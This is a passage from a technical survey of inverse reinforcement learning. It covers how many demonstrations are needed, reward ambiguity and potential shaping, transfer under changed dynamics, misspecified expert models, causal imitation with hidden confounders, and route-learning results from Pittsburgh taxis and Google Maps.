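| ρ | probability of the rarest combination that a given group of drivers does reach |

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes the most convenient access possible. The learner can name any state and action, and gets back a random next state and the expert's action. Even so, in the worst case every algorithm needs a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to

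H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε².

Sampling every state and action equally often is close to optimal, because the number of queries it needs matches this formula up to logarithmic factors. For a large problem, doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the number of queries. The traffic description with twenty yes-or-no facts has about a million states, so S² alone is about a trillion.

With fixed records, *Offline Inverse RL* counts the expert's trips and the other people's trips separately. The number of expert trips that is enough grows in proportion to

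log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − ρ)),

where ρ now refers to the expert's own trips. The permitted error ε doesn't appear, because one visit to a state is enough if the expert is consistent. For the driver who went via B on one morning in a hundred, the formula gives the same figure as before, about 300 trips for 95% confidence. The other people's trips have to show where actions lead, which may be random, so their number does depend on the error. It grows in proportion to

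H³Z(M + log(1/δ)) log(1/δ)/ε²,

plus a term that ensures the record includes the rarest combination.

These formulas don't show whether a fixed record is more or less efficient than queries. The 2023 formula gives a minimum amount of data for any algorithm that estimates the whole feasible set. The offline formulas give an amount that is enough for one algorithm to estimate the inner and outer sets, and *Offline Inverse RL* leaves open whether a better algorithm could need less.

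With limited data, the estimated inner set may also contain rewards that don't belong there. A second algorithm in *Offline Inverse RL* prevents this by keeping a reward in the inner set only if it fits every version of the dynamics that is reasonably consistent with the data. With high probability, the true feasible set then contains the algorithm's inner set and lies within its outer set. This guarantee adds a term to the amount of data required. The term grows with H⁶/(ρε²), so making trips twice as long multiplies it by 64.

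Researchers can use the paper's approach to check rewards that come from other methods. The check classifies each proposed reward as feasible, infeasible or undecided, and it takes little computing time. The paper tries the check on highway driving data, using rewards that people can interpret.

### The cost of not knowing the policy

Having a million states would matter less if a few features could describe them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, researchers often assume that both the rewards and the dynamics are weighted sums of d known features, so the amount of data needed depends on d instead of the number of states, S.

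*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* finds that this works for inverse reinforcement learning only if the learner already has the expert's policy. In that case, it can estimate the feasible set by exploring the environment for a number of trips that grows with

H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

which doesn't depend on the number of states. If it has to learn the policy from samples, it needs at least as many samples of the expert's actions as there are states. This holds even if the expert never varies and answers questions about any state.

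Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, use a simple example to prove that missing even one of the expert's choices can leave a learner unable to determine the feasible set, which is the set of weights that fit her behaviour. The example amounts to a city with many junctions, where each trip consists of one turn and the only feature is whether the driver turns right. If she turns right at every junction, any weight from 0 to 1 fits. If she turns left at just one, only a weight of zero fits, since a positive weight would make her left turn a mistake and a negative weight would make all her right turns mistakes. A learner that has seen only right turns but missed one junction can't tell whether the feasible set is the whole range from 0 to 1 or just zero.

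The features help little because they describe the rewards and dynamics, while the expert's policy still has a separate entry for every junction.

### Scoring rewards by how well they fit

The city example also suggests that the feasible set is too strict. One left turn among a thousand junctions is a small departure from "likes turning right", but it rules that reward out completely. Lazzati and colleagues propose to measure the departure instead. Their score for a reward r is

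best possible total under r − the expert's total under r,

so a lower score means a better fit, and every reward in the feasible set scores zero. If trips start equally often at each of a thousand junctions, a weight of 1 on turning right scores 0.001 for the driver with the one exception. Missing a few junctions therefore changes the estimated score very little.

In the paper's illustration, a person chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another gives the cake 1 and the other two 0. Neither is feasible, because both rank the cake first. But the first scores 0.01 and the second scores 1, where lower is better. This matches the obvious judgement that the first reward describes someone who eats muffins much better.

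With this score, the learner answers a yes-or-no question about one reward at a time instead of describing an infinite set of rewards. If the learner can explore the environment and a few features describe it, the amount of exploration needed no longer depends on the number of states. Lazzati and colleagues also cover experts whose total reward falls short of the best possible by a limited amount.

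For a fixed record, the gain is smaller. The best possible total depends on actions nobody tried, so the score itself becomes uncertain, and Lazzati and colleagues replace it with versions that allow for this. The data needed to learn the dynamics then grow with

H⁴(S + log(1/δ)) log(1/δ)/(ε²ρ),

where ρ again measures how well the record covers the rarest combinations. The number of states is back in the formula. Lazzati and colleagues leave an offline method for large problems with features to future work.

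The score also can't single out the true reward. The zero reward gets a perfect score of zero, and dividing any reward by ten divides its score by ten, so scores are comparable only between rewards of similar size. "Likes turning right" and "likes reaching the hospital" both score zero for the driver at the original junction, so the score can't show which is right, although it is useful for rejecting bad explanations.

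### When the roads are swapped

If the car only has to imitate the driver on her usual roads, it doesn't matter which of the two rewards is correct. With either one, the car turns right and reaches the hospital.

Now suppose that roadworks swap the two roads, so that the right turn leads to the park and the left turn to the hospital. A planner rewarded for turning right drives to the park, while one rewarded for reaching the hospital turns left. Another thousand trips on the original roads wouldn't help to choose between the two rewards, because both predict the same turn on every one of those trips.

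The two rewards are an example of *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Assign a number, called a potential, to every place. For each move, add a bonus equal to the potential of the new place minus the potential of the old one. Over a whole trip, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential after the end of the trip counts as zero, the bonuses add up to minus the potential of the starting point, which is the same for every route. The bonuses therefore never change which policy is best. (With a discount factor γ, the potential of the new place is multiplied by γ, and the same cancellation works.)

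If the hospital has a potential of 1 and everything else has a potential of 0, turning right at the junction raises the reward by 1, because it leads to the hospital, and ending the trip at the hospital lowers the reward by 1. Adding these adjustments to "likes reaching the hospital" moves its whole reward from the place to the turn, which gives "likes turning right".

Whether the bonus and the matching penalty cancel depends on the roads. In the formula for the feasible set, V is the potential, and the average V of the next state is computed from the dynamics under which the expert drove. If the roads change, turning right still earns the bonus, but the matching penalty is now at the end of a different road, so the two may no longer cancel.

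### Watching the expert on two sets of roads

If someone can watch the driver after the swap, they can also use it to find out what she wants. Suppose her choices vary a little, as in the maximum entropy model, so that the log odds of turning right equal the difference between the two totals. Let a be how much more she likes turning right than turning left, and b how much more she likes the hospital than the park.

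On the original roads, she turns right on 90% of trips, so

a + b = log 9.

On the swapped roads, she turns right on 20% of trips, so

a − b = log(1/4).

Solving the two equations gives a = log 1.5, or about 0.41, and b = log 6, or about 1.79. She slightly prefers right turns, but the destination matters more than four times as much to her. Only the constants that could be added equally to both turns or to both places remain undetermined, and they don't affect her choices here.

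If the driver always makes the same choice on the same roads, two sets of roads give only inequalities on a and b. Suppose she turns right before the swap and left after it. Then b must be at least as large as the absolute value of a. So the hospital matters at least as much to her as the turn, but the record doesn't show how much more.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit several earlier papers with showing that, for experts who vary in this way, demonstrations under as few as two sets of dynamics can be enough to determine the reward, apart from a constant. The dynamics have to differ enough. If the roadworks only resurface the roads, the second record repeats the equation for a + b and doesn't help separate a from b. Some of the earlier results also assume that the learner knows the expert's policy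 under both sets of dynamics, but a record can only approximate it.

More trips on one set of roads improve the estimate of a + b. If the driver turns right 90% of the time, the typical error is about 0.33 after 100 trips and 0.03 after 10,000. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a general version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. With n expert trips, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and so does the gap between the learned reward's predictions of whole trips and the best predictions any such reward could make. The result holds even if the record covers the states unevenly and no reward of this form describes the expert exactly.

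The error measure behind the fast rate counts a mistake in the weights only as far as it would change the predicted behaviour on the recorded roads. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount changes nothing there, so that mistake counts as zero. The fast rate therefore applies only to the part of the reward that the record can settle, and it does not contradict the ambiguity.

### Choosing where the expert drives next

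If demonstrations under different dynamics are useful, a learner with access to an expert should choose the dynamics carefully. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or a table's friction, but each demonstration takes up a skilled operator's time. Villin and colleagues developed a method for choosing from a fixed list of environments.

The method starts with a warm-up phase, in which the expert demonstrates the task in each environment in turn until the learner has a rough estimate of the reward. The learner then works out how much a demonstration in each environment would reveal about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, asks for one where it expects to learn most, updates the estimate and repeats. On the driver's roads, it would keep alternating between the original and the swapped roads, because trips on the first reveal only a + b and trips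 on the second only a − b.

Villin and colleagues prove that the largest loss in any environment on the list shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. After the warm-up, the rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the environments can reveal, not on how many environments there are. If a hundred environments reveal only five aspects between them, the guarantee is twenty times better than the one for going through the list in turn. If the best policy in an unlisted environment depends on an aspect that no listed environment reveals, an extra error remains there no matter how many demonstrations are added.

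The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows the maximum entropy rule with a known amount of randomness. The loss increases in proportion to how much worse the expert does than this rule predicts.

In one experiment, a simulated expert navigated 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares, three of which were goals with different rewards. Active selection reached the same worst-case loss with 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did with 100. The claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result, but the version that achieved it skipped the warm-up that the proof requires. The version with a warm-up took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with it.

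The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These mazes are informative because an expert who wanders at random through the open squares shows that those squares are all worth the same.

Another experiment used randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations, and Villin and colleagues then tested it in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest loss of reward in any of them, multiplied by 100. In the first column, the training environments all differed to a similar degree, and in the second, some were much more unusual than others.

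| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method that designs environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inference from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to a fixed record. The inferred reward transferred worse than the cloned policy when all the demonstrations came from one environment, although transfer is supposed to be the main advantage of inferring a reward. With demonstrations from several evenly varied environments, reward inference did far better than cloning from one environment, even without active selection.

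The comparison puts reward inference at a disadvantage because every combination of state and action had its own feature, so nothing learned about one combination applied to another. A few features that recur across environments, such as minutes and tolls, would leave less of the reward undetermined. But the experiment does show that a reward doesn't necessarily transfer between environments.

### Averaging over everything that fits

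If the expert isn't available for more demonstrations, a planner in a new environment has to act on some reward from the feasible set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three ways to do this. Many methods pick one feasible reward, with no assurance that it is the right one. A planner can instead choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across the feasible rewards, but this may be overcautious and is hard to compute. The third way, which Ramachandran and Amir also used, is to plan with the average of the feasible rewards.

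The set is infinite, so averaging over it requires a limit on which rewards to include. Lazzati and Metelli choose limits under which every policy is optimal for an equal share of the rewards. They show that the obvious limit, letting every reward lie between −1 and 1 and treating all of them as equally likely, favors some policies before anyone has watched the expert, because those policies are optimal for a larger share of the rewards.

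If the expert always acts optimally, the average is then 1 for the action she took and 0 for every other action in each state she visited. In unvisited states, the algorithm gives all actions the same reward. If the expert follows the maximum entropy rule, the average is the logarithm of each action's probability, which van der Laan and colleagues also used as a stand-in for the reward.

A learner can compute this average from the expert's record alone, without knowing the dynamics. If the expert is consistent, the record must contain enough trips to cover every state she visits. If there are 50 such states and the rarest appears on 1% of trips, about 700 trips are enough to cover them all with 95% confidence, provided each trip is long enough.

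But the average for a consistent expert is the trivial reward from the start of this section with 1 added to every number. At the driver's junction, it rewards turning right, so planning with it after the swap leads to the park. Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show similar behaviour. Their expert moved right across a grid for a few squares and then stopped. In the new environment, the controls were reversed, so "right" moved the traveller left. The policy planned with the average reward still tended to repeat the expert's commands.

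This follows from treating all policies as equally likely beforehand. Most people would say that a driver is more likely to be going to a hospital than to be fond of right turns, so they would expect her to turn left after the swap. They are using knowledge about drivers, which the average excludes by design. Ramachandran and Amir's prior for planning problems, in which a few goal states have high rewards, would favour the hospital.

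### Which remedies a fixed record permits

| Remedy | What it needs | Available with a fixed record? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner and outer sets | The expert's trips, and other data on untried actions to avoid the negative result | Yes |
| Reward compatibility | The expert's trips and data on the dynamics | Yes, for problems with few states |
| Average of the feasible set | The expert's trips | Yes, but the result may only repeat her actions |
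| Comparing two sets of dynamics | The expert's trips under both | Only if the record already includes both |
| Active selection | An expert who will demonstrate in chosen environments | No |

Villin and colleagues also describe a version of active selection that chooses all the environments in advance. This removes the need to return to the expert after each demonstration, but someone still has to plan the recording beforehand.

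An existing record may happen to include several sets of dynamics, for example because a bridge closed for a month, a new road opened, or rush hour made one route slower than another. If the same driver appears in the record before and after such a change, the researcher can use her trips from both periods to distinguish between rewards that fit either period alone equally well. The researcher needs to know when the change happened and how it affected the roads. The driver's goals must also have stayed the same, which the record can't always confirm. If a flood closes the bridge, she may turn left because that is now the way to the hospital, or because she is no longer going there.

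## When the expert errs or acts on unrecorded information

A researcher can infer what a driver wants from her trips only under two assumptions. She must act nearly optimally, in a sense the researcher can describe, and the record must contain what she saw when she acted. Even when both hold, the researcher still can't tell whether she likes right turns or likes the hospital. If either assumption fails, the inferred reward can be wrong in new ways, and more recordings may only make the wrong answer look more certain.

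### Goals and mistakes in the same behaviour

Suppose the driver who turns right to the hospital wants to go to the park, but always picks the worst road for getting there. Her record would look the same as that of a competent driver who wants to go to the hospital. Swapping the roads wouldn't help tell the two apart, because both would then turn left.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all her biases and lapses. They show that any reward fits any policy, because for each reward some planner would produce that policy. They assume that the observer knows the whole policy, so more demonstrations would not solve the problem.

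An observer who knows nothing about the planner can't choose a policy that guarantees a small loss either. If the hospital is worth 1 to the driver and the park −1, or the other way round, a car that picks the wrong place loses 2 compared with picking the right one. Tossing a coin gives an expected loss of 1, and no policy has a lower expected loss in the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that for any policy, some reward makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

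The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the shortest:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does what she does, whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action she takes, 0 for the others |
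| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action she takes, 0 for the others |

Adding one instruction to a program for any planner and reward that fit her behaviour turns it into a program for her policy. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three explanations in the table each add only a few lines of code to that program, so all three are close to the minimum length.

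A sensible explanation of a shopper's choices probably needs a longer program, because it has to state how large each of her biases is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include the sizes of such effects. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, and the comparison depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which that explanation is very short.

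The argument about opposites is harder to rebut. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and takes only a couple of extra program instructions, so we can't use simplicity to tell a driver who wants to reach the hospital from one who wants to avoid it and always fails.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we dismiss the second driver because of what we already believe about people, not because of anything she did. They call such beliefs "normative assumptions" and say that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Every method in this field relies on at least one. The Boltzmann model, for example, assumes that people usually choose what is better for them.

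Behavioural cloning copies both the driver's goals and her mistakes, so it doesn't have to separate them. If inverse reinforcement learning separates them wrongly and infers the reversed reward, a competent planner using that reward drives to the park, which neither the driver nor her clone has ever done.

Ordinary mistakes matter more in practice than perfectly perverse ones. Suppose the driver on the original road map would pay the toll only to save more than 12 minutes, but she believes the free lane takes 25 minutes because of roadworks that ended long ago. She pays to go via A every day, although this saves her only 10 minutes, so she loses the equivalent of two minutes each time. A learner that knows the true travel times and assumes she chooses well will conclude that she would pay the toll to save less than 10 minutes. On the original map, the clone and the planner both repeat her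 mistake. But the planner also applies its estimate elsewhere. With an average estimate of 5 minutes, it will pay the toll to save 9 minutes on a road she knows well, where she would not have paid.

### How wrong a model of the expert can be

No model of a driver will ever be perfect, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for three common models: strict optimality, the Boltzmann model, and a version of maximum entropy that works action by action. They ask whether a learner with unlimited data but a wrong model would infer a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one.

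Assuming strict optimality leaves no room for expert error. The Boltzmann model correctly identifies the optimal policies for any expert who takes every action at least occasionally and whose most frequent action in each state is the best one, regardless of how she distributes her other choices. A driver who takes the better of two roads on 60% of mornings meets this condition. A planner using the inferred reward takes that road every morning and so outperforms her. A clone that always takes her most frequent action does equally well, while one that copies her frequencies takes the worse road on the other 40% of mornings.

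If she usually takes the worse road, the condition fails. The clone that copies her action frequencies then makes the mistake as often as she does, and the planner makes it every time.

A stricter test requires the learned reward to rank all policies correctly, including the poor ones. With the Boltzmann model, the only error that preserves this ranking is a wrong value for α, which represents confidence in the expert's skill. Halving α doubles all the inferred differences in reward, which does not change the ranking.

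None of the three models passes either test if the learner has the wrong dynamics or discount factor. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor need not give nearly correct results, though in 2022 they had presumed that it would. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. However small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics, the distance can be 0.5 or more, which they consider very large.

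Potential shaping explains why a wrong discount factor can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a researcher assumes a discount factor of 0.95 when the driver's is 0.99, and the hospital has a potential of 100. Shaping then adds a bonus of 95 for turning right and a penalty of 100 one step later. At 0.95 the two cancel, so the driver's recorded choices are consistent with a reward that includes them. At 0.99 the penalty counts as 99, so the two sum to −4, which is enough to send the car to the park if the driver prefers the hospital by only 1 or 2 points. With a larger potential, a smaller error in the discount factor has the same effect. Studies of how people discount the future produce a fairly wide range of estimates, so a small error is almost certain.

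An expert's policy estimated from a finite record always contains some error, and even small errors can be just as misleading. In the Boltzmann model, and any other model where the policy varies continuously with the reward, two rewards that are almost as far apart as possible can produce almost identical policies. For example, two drivers with very slight but opposite preferences between two roads might take the first road on 50.5% and 49.5% of mornings.

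These results concern guarantees and don't imply that a typical inference fails. The distance also ignores the size of a reward, so it can be large even when the error does little harm. A planner that gets a nearly indifferent driver's preference backwards leaves her barely worse off. Skalse and Abate add that limiting the candidate rewards may remove some of the worst cases. For instance, a reward that depends only on minutes and tolls can't include a potential of 100 at the hospital. But the true reward has to be among the remaining candidates.

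Cloning uses no discount factor and no model of the expert's reasoning, so most of this doesn't affect it. A small error in the estimated policy stays small in the states the expert visited, although its effects may build up over a long trip.

### Evidence about how good the expert is

Comparing people of different skill can reduce the dependence on a single model. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, give the example of a racing team with data from professionals, test drivers and juniors. They assume one optimal expert and several weaker ones, all judged by the same reward, with a known limit on how far each weaker expert's return falls below the optimum. A reward is feasible only if the best expert is optimal under it and every other expert stays within her limit.

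On the road map, suppose a colleague with the same priorities always takes the free route, and we know that this costs him at most the equivalent of 3 minutes. His route counts as 30 minutes and the best one as 20 + t, so

30 − (20 + t) ≤ 3, or t ≥ 7.

The original driver's trips showed that t is below 10. Together, the two records put t between 7 and 10. If all values in that range are equally likely, the probability that the toll link is better at B falls from 0.8 to one third.

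Demonstrations from a second, weaker expert help identify the reward if that expert behaves differently from the best one and is known to be nearly as good. They add nothing if the two behave the same way or if the weaker expert's loss could be any size. Poiani and colleagues show that weaker experts limit the rewards only of actions that they take and the best expert doesn't. They also find that estimating the resulting smaller set of possible rewards takes more data than the single-expert problem. It is difficult to set a limit on how much worse the weaker expert is. Lap times may provide one for racing drivers, but for most tasks the loss would have to be judged under a reward that nobody has yet identified.

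Ranking requires less from an instructor, who only has to say which of two trips was worse, not by how much. If the instructor ranks trips to the hospital above trips to the park, that rules out the reversed reward. Failed attempts can also help if someone labels them as failures. A learner's skid into a ditch shows states that a careful driver avoids, and a reward that scores this trip below the successful ones will discourage visiting those states. For an old archive of driving data, there may be nobody to rank or label the trips.

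Another option is to assume only that the expert's loss lies in a known range, as Lazzati and colleagues do. If the driver with the outdated belief about roadworks may lose up to 2 minutes a trip, her choice of A implies that t is at most 12 instead of 10. This bound just includes the true value of 12, but the prediction is less certain, since the toll link is now better at B with probability two thirds instead of 0.8. If the expert is known to make some mistakes, the range of losses can start above zero. This also excludes the reward that is zero everywhere, because nobody can lose anything under it. In their analysis, the amount of data needed to learn the dynamics grows at the same rate as for an optimal expert.

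### One chart and two kinds of patient

An expert can also be entirely right and still look inconsistent. Suppose 100 patients have identical charts, but 40 of them look gravely ill to the doctor at the bedside. She treats those 40 and none of the others. Because nobody records how the patients looked, the data show her treating some patients and not others for no apparent reason.

The record therefore contains one state, in which the doctor treats 40% of the time. The Boltzmann model, with α = 1, turns this into a difference in value between treating and not treating of

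log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41.

The doctor followed a strict rule and never hesitated, but the estimate of −0.41 makes her look close to indifferent, leaning slightly against treatment. The estimate depends on how many patients happened to look gravely ill. If 70 had, the same rule would have given +0.85, and she would have seemed to favour treatment. Ten thousand more charts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

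A cloned policy that copies the expert's treatment frequencies treats a random 40% of patients, but a planner that maximises the inferred reward treats nobody, because the inferred reward for treatment is negative (−0.41).

| Policy | Gravely ill patients left untreated | Other patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0 | 0 |
| Clone that copies frequencies | 24 | 24 |
| Planner with the inferred reward | 40 | 0 |
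| Treat everyone | 0 | 60 |

Both learned policies are much worse than the doctor, and no policy based on the chart alone could match her. If leaving a gravely ill patient untreated is c times as bad as treating someone who doesn't need it, the clone scores 24c + 24 and the planner scores 40c, where lower is better. The planner therefore does more harm when c is above 1.5, which is also when treating everyone would be better than treating nobody. In that range, the planner's policy is the worst in the table and the clone's is somewhere in the middle. The planner's policy happens to be the best available when c is below 1.5.

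The Boltzmann model's tolerance for error doesn't help here, because the model requires the expert's most frequent action to be the best one. The expert most often doesn't treat patients with this chart, and that may well not be the best single rule for them.

The same record could come from a careless doctor, one who is nearly indifferent between the options, or one who sees something the learner doesn't, and the learner can't tell which. Driving data has similar gaps. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of human drivers hearing horns and screeching tyres, which cameras and laser sensors don't pick up.

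### When a causal diagram allows imitation

Some unrecorded information is less harmful. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) identify when a learner can perform as well as an expert who saw more. They note that both behavioral cloning and inverse reinforcement learning assume that the learner has all the expert's inputs.

In one example, drones film a highway from above and record the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also uses. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the right action depends on both the traffic and the light, and the light is on half the time regardless of the traffic. The driver always acts correctly and scores 1. At each recorded traffic state she takes each action half the time, so a clone that perfectly matches these frequencies acts at random and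 scores 0.5.

To find out whether this will happen, a researcher draws a *causal diagram*, with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, including causes that nobody recorded. The researcher then deletes all arrows that lead out of the action and checks whether some set of recorded variables blocks every remaining connection between the action and the result. If such a set exists, the learner can copy how often the expert takes each action given those variables, and its results will have the same distribution as the expert's. Zhang and colleagues prove that if no such set exists, the diagram alone can't justify any imitating policy.

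For the 100 patients, the grave look affects both the treatment and the patient's chance of recovery. That connection remains after we delete the arrow from treatment to recovery, and nothing on the chart blocks it. Suppose instead that the doctor treats 40% of patients because that is how often a bed is free, and that free beds affect recovery only by making treatment possible. Deleting the same arrow then leaves no connection, and a clone that treats a random 40% gets the same average result as the doctor. The record is identical in both cases, so we can tell which diagram is correct only by knowing how the doctor decides.

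A learner can also do worse by using more of the record. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the drone data included whether a car on the left braked. That car reacted to both the hidden tail light and the weather, which also affected the driver's reward. If the left-hand car brakes while the light is off, bad weather is the likely reason, so taking that car into account creates a link between the light and the weather. Zhang and colleagues summed the differences in probability between each learner's results and the driver's. The total was 0.29 for a clone that used both cars and 0.002 for one that ignored the left-hand car.

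Even when the diagram fails the test, the learner can sometimes match the doctor's results on average. The record must include a later measurement, such as a blood test, through which both the treatment and the hidden illness have all their effect on recovery, and the data must show how treatment changes that measurement. The learner can then look for a policy that produces the same distribution of blood test results as the doctor's. This reproduces her patients' recovery on average, but not her decision for each patient.

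### Adding an inferred reward

The highway example involves a single decision. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the approach to a series of decisions, where the learner needs a suitable set of recorded variables for each one.

Inverse reinforcement learning can start from the same sets. The learner uses the diagram to decide which variables its policy may depend on, then infers a reward and plans within that limit. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this with causal cloning in a simulation where the diagram passes the test. The cloned policy matched the expert, while the policy from the inferred reward did better than the expert because the researchers had also given the learner some information about the form of the reward.

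Errors can also compound in longer tasks. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robots to walk through mazes in an unrecorded wind. The expert knew which way its body was facing. The learner had only a compass that the wind disturbed, and the wind changed after training. Robots trained with methods that used the compass learned to turn when it pointed a certain way, walked into walls and almost never reached the goal.

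Causal methods did not use the compass and did much better, at least in short mazes. The table gives their success rates as a share of the expert's. Causal GAIL, the second method, trains a network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the learner when the network classifies its behaviour as the expert's.

| Maze | Steps in a successful run | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL |
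|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium | about 300 | 88.9% | 84.6% |
| Four-legged robot, large | about 700 | 71.2% | 13.1% |
| Humanoid robot, medium | over 1,000 | 30.8% | 0% |

Tagor and colleagues then combined the causal approach with two newer methods. The combinations averaged 90% of the expert's success rate across all the tasks and sometimes exceeded the expert's rate. To keep the calculation manageable over a thousand steps, they chose variables only from a short window of recent steps, which is correct if older events have no lasting influence and the diagram repeats over time.

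One of the two methods, Causal SQIL, gives a fixed reward of 1 for the expert's recorded steps and 0 for the learner's own, instead of inferring what the expert wants. This is much like the trivial reward that only restates a policy. Its advantage over cloning comes from practice in the maze, where the learner learns to return to states the expert visited, and such practice isn't possible with a fixed record and no simulator.

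The formal test failed in these mazes because the direction the robot faced influenced the expert but was not recorded. The policies still worked because the recorded variables, such as position and joint angles, contained enough information. Tagor and colleagues also knew the diagram because they had built the mazes. For the doctor's 100 patients, someone would have to find out what she looks at before deciding. That is much less to ask for than her whole policy, and if she is no longer available, a colleague on the same ward may know.

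## Driving: rewards learned from recorded trips

Choosing a route suits inverse reinforcement learning better than most tasks. The road map supplies the dynamics, because each turn leads to a known road, and most of the routes a driver might consider are acceptable. The reward still has to be learned, because people often don't take the fastest route. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) cites a study of 102 drivers in which only 35% of 2,517 trips followed the fastest route according to a popular commercial planner.

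### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They matched the readings to a map of over 300,000 road segments, split them into about 13,000 trips, and discarded the roughly 30% that were too short, too noisy or went in circles. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403.

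The reward had 22 features, which counted a route's miles for each road type, each speed and each number of lanes, and its turns of each kind. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the feature weights were the same for every destination, so a trip to anywhere in the city helps to estimate all 22 weights.

Given the start and end of each test trip, every method predicted the route in between.

| Method | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
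|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, from road speeds | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin (recorded routes must beat the alternatives clearly) | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action model, best route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy performed best, but the action-by-action model achieved most of its improvement over the fastest route, so learning the drivers' preferences mattered more than the choice between the two models.

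In the companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues compared a learned reward with models that count past turns at each intersection, which is a simple form of behavioural cloning. Of 55,725 turns, the best counting model predicted 86.2% correctly and the learned reward predicted 91.0%. Adding the time of day, the day of the week and traffic reports to the reward raised its accuracy to 93.2%.

A counting model predicted turns less accurately when it used a more precise destination. It predicted 85.8% of turns when the whole map was one destination area, but only 59.3% when the map was divided into four million small areas, because few earlier trips through the same intersection had ended in the same area. For whole routes, the best counting model matched 30% of trips, the fastest route 44% and the learned reward 61%. A neural network could have shared information between similar intersections,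 so these results are stronger evidence against tables of past turns than against cloning in general.

### Google Maps

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* used trips from one city. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied the same idea to a worldwide network of about 200 million road segments, with 110 million recorded trips for training and 10 million for testing.

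At this size, a reward takes far less storage than a policy. The correct turn at an intersection depends on where the driver is going, so a policy table needs an entry for every pair of road segment and destination, about 40 quadrillion in all. A reward needs only one number for each possible move from one segment to the next. Google can compute these numbers in advance, store them, and use an ordinary fast search to find the best route when someone asks for directions.

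Learning the reward is harder. The maximum entropy method repeatedly calculates how likely every route is, which takes a lot of computation on a large map. Finding only the best route takes much less, but a model based on drivers always taking that route works badly when drivers are inconsistent. Google's researchers combined the two approaches in a method called *receding horizon inverse planning*. For the next few road segments, the model gives every option a probability, as maximum entropy does. Beyond that, it assumes that the driver takes the best route to the destination. Switching after ten segments worked best, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing nearby options carefully and approximating the rest.

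They also divided the world into regions, each with its own reward, and merged stretches of road where the driver has no choice to make. Training the final system took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

The baseline was Google's estimated travel time plus penalties that engineers had tuned by hand, for example for U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the baseline's best route exactly matched 42.8% of car trips, and the learned reward's best route matched 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the relative gain was about 24%, but the researchers tested these only in nine metropolitan areas.

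Results for cars in those nine areas show where the improvement came from.

| Costs used to choose the route | Trips matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Travel time alone | 40.3% |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned weights on road features | 45.5% |
| A separate learned reward for every road segment | 49.3% |
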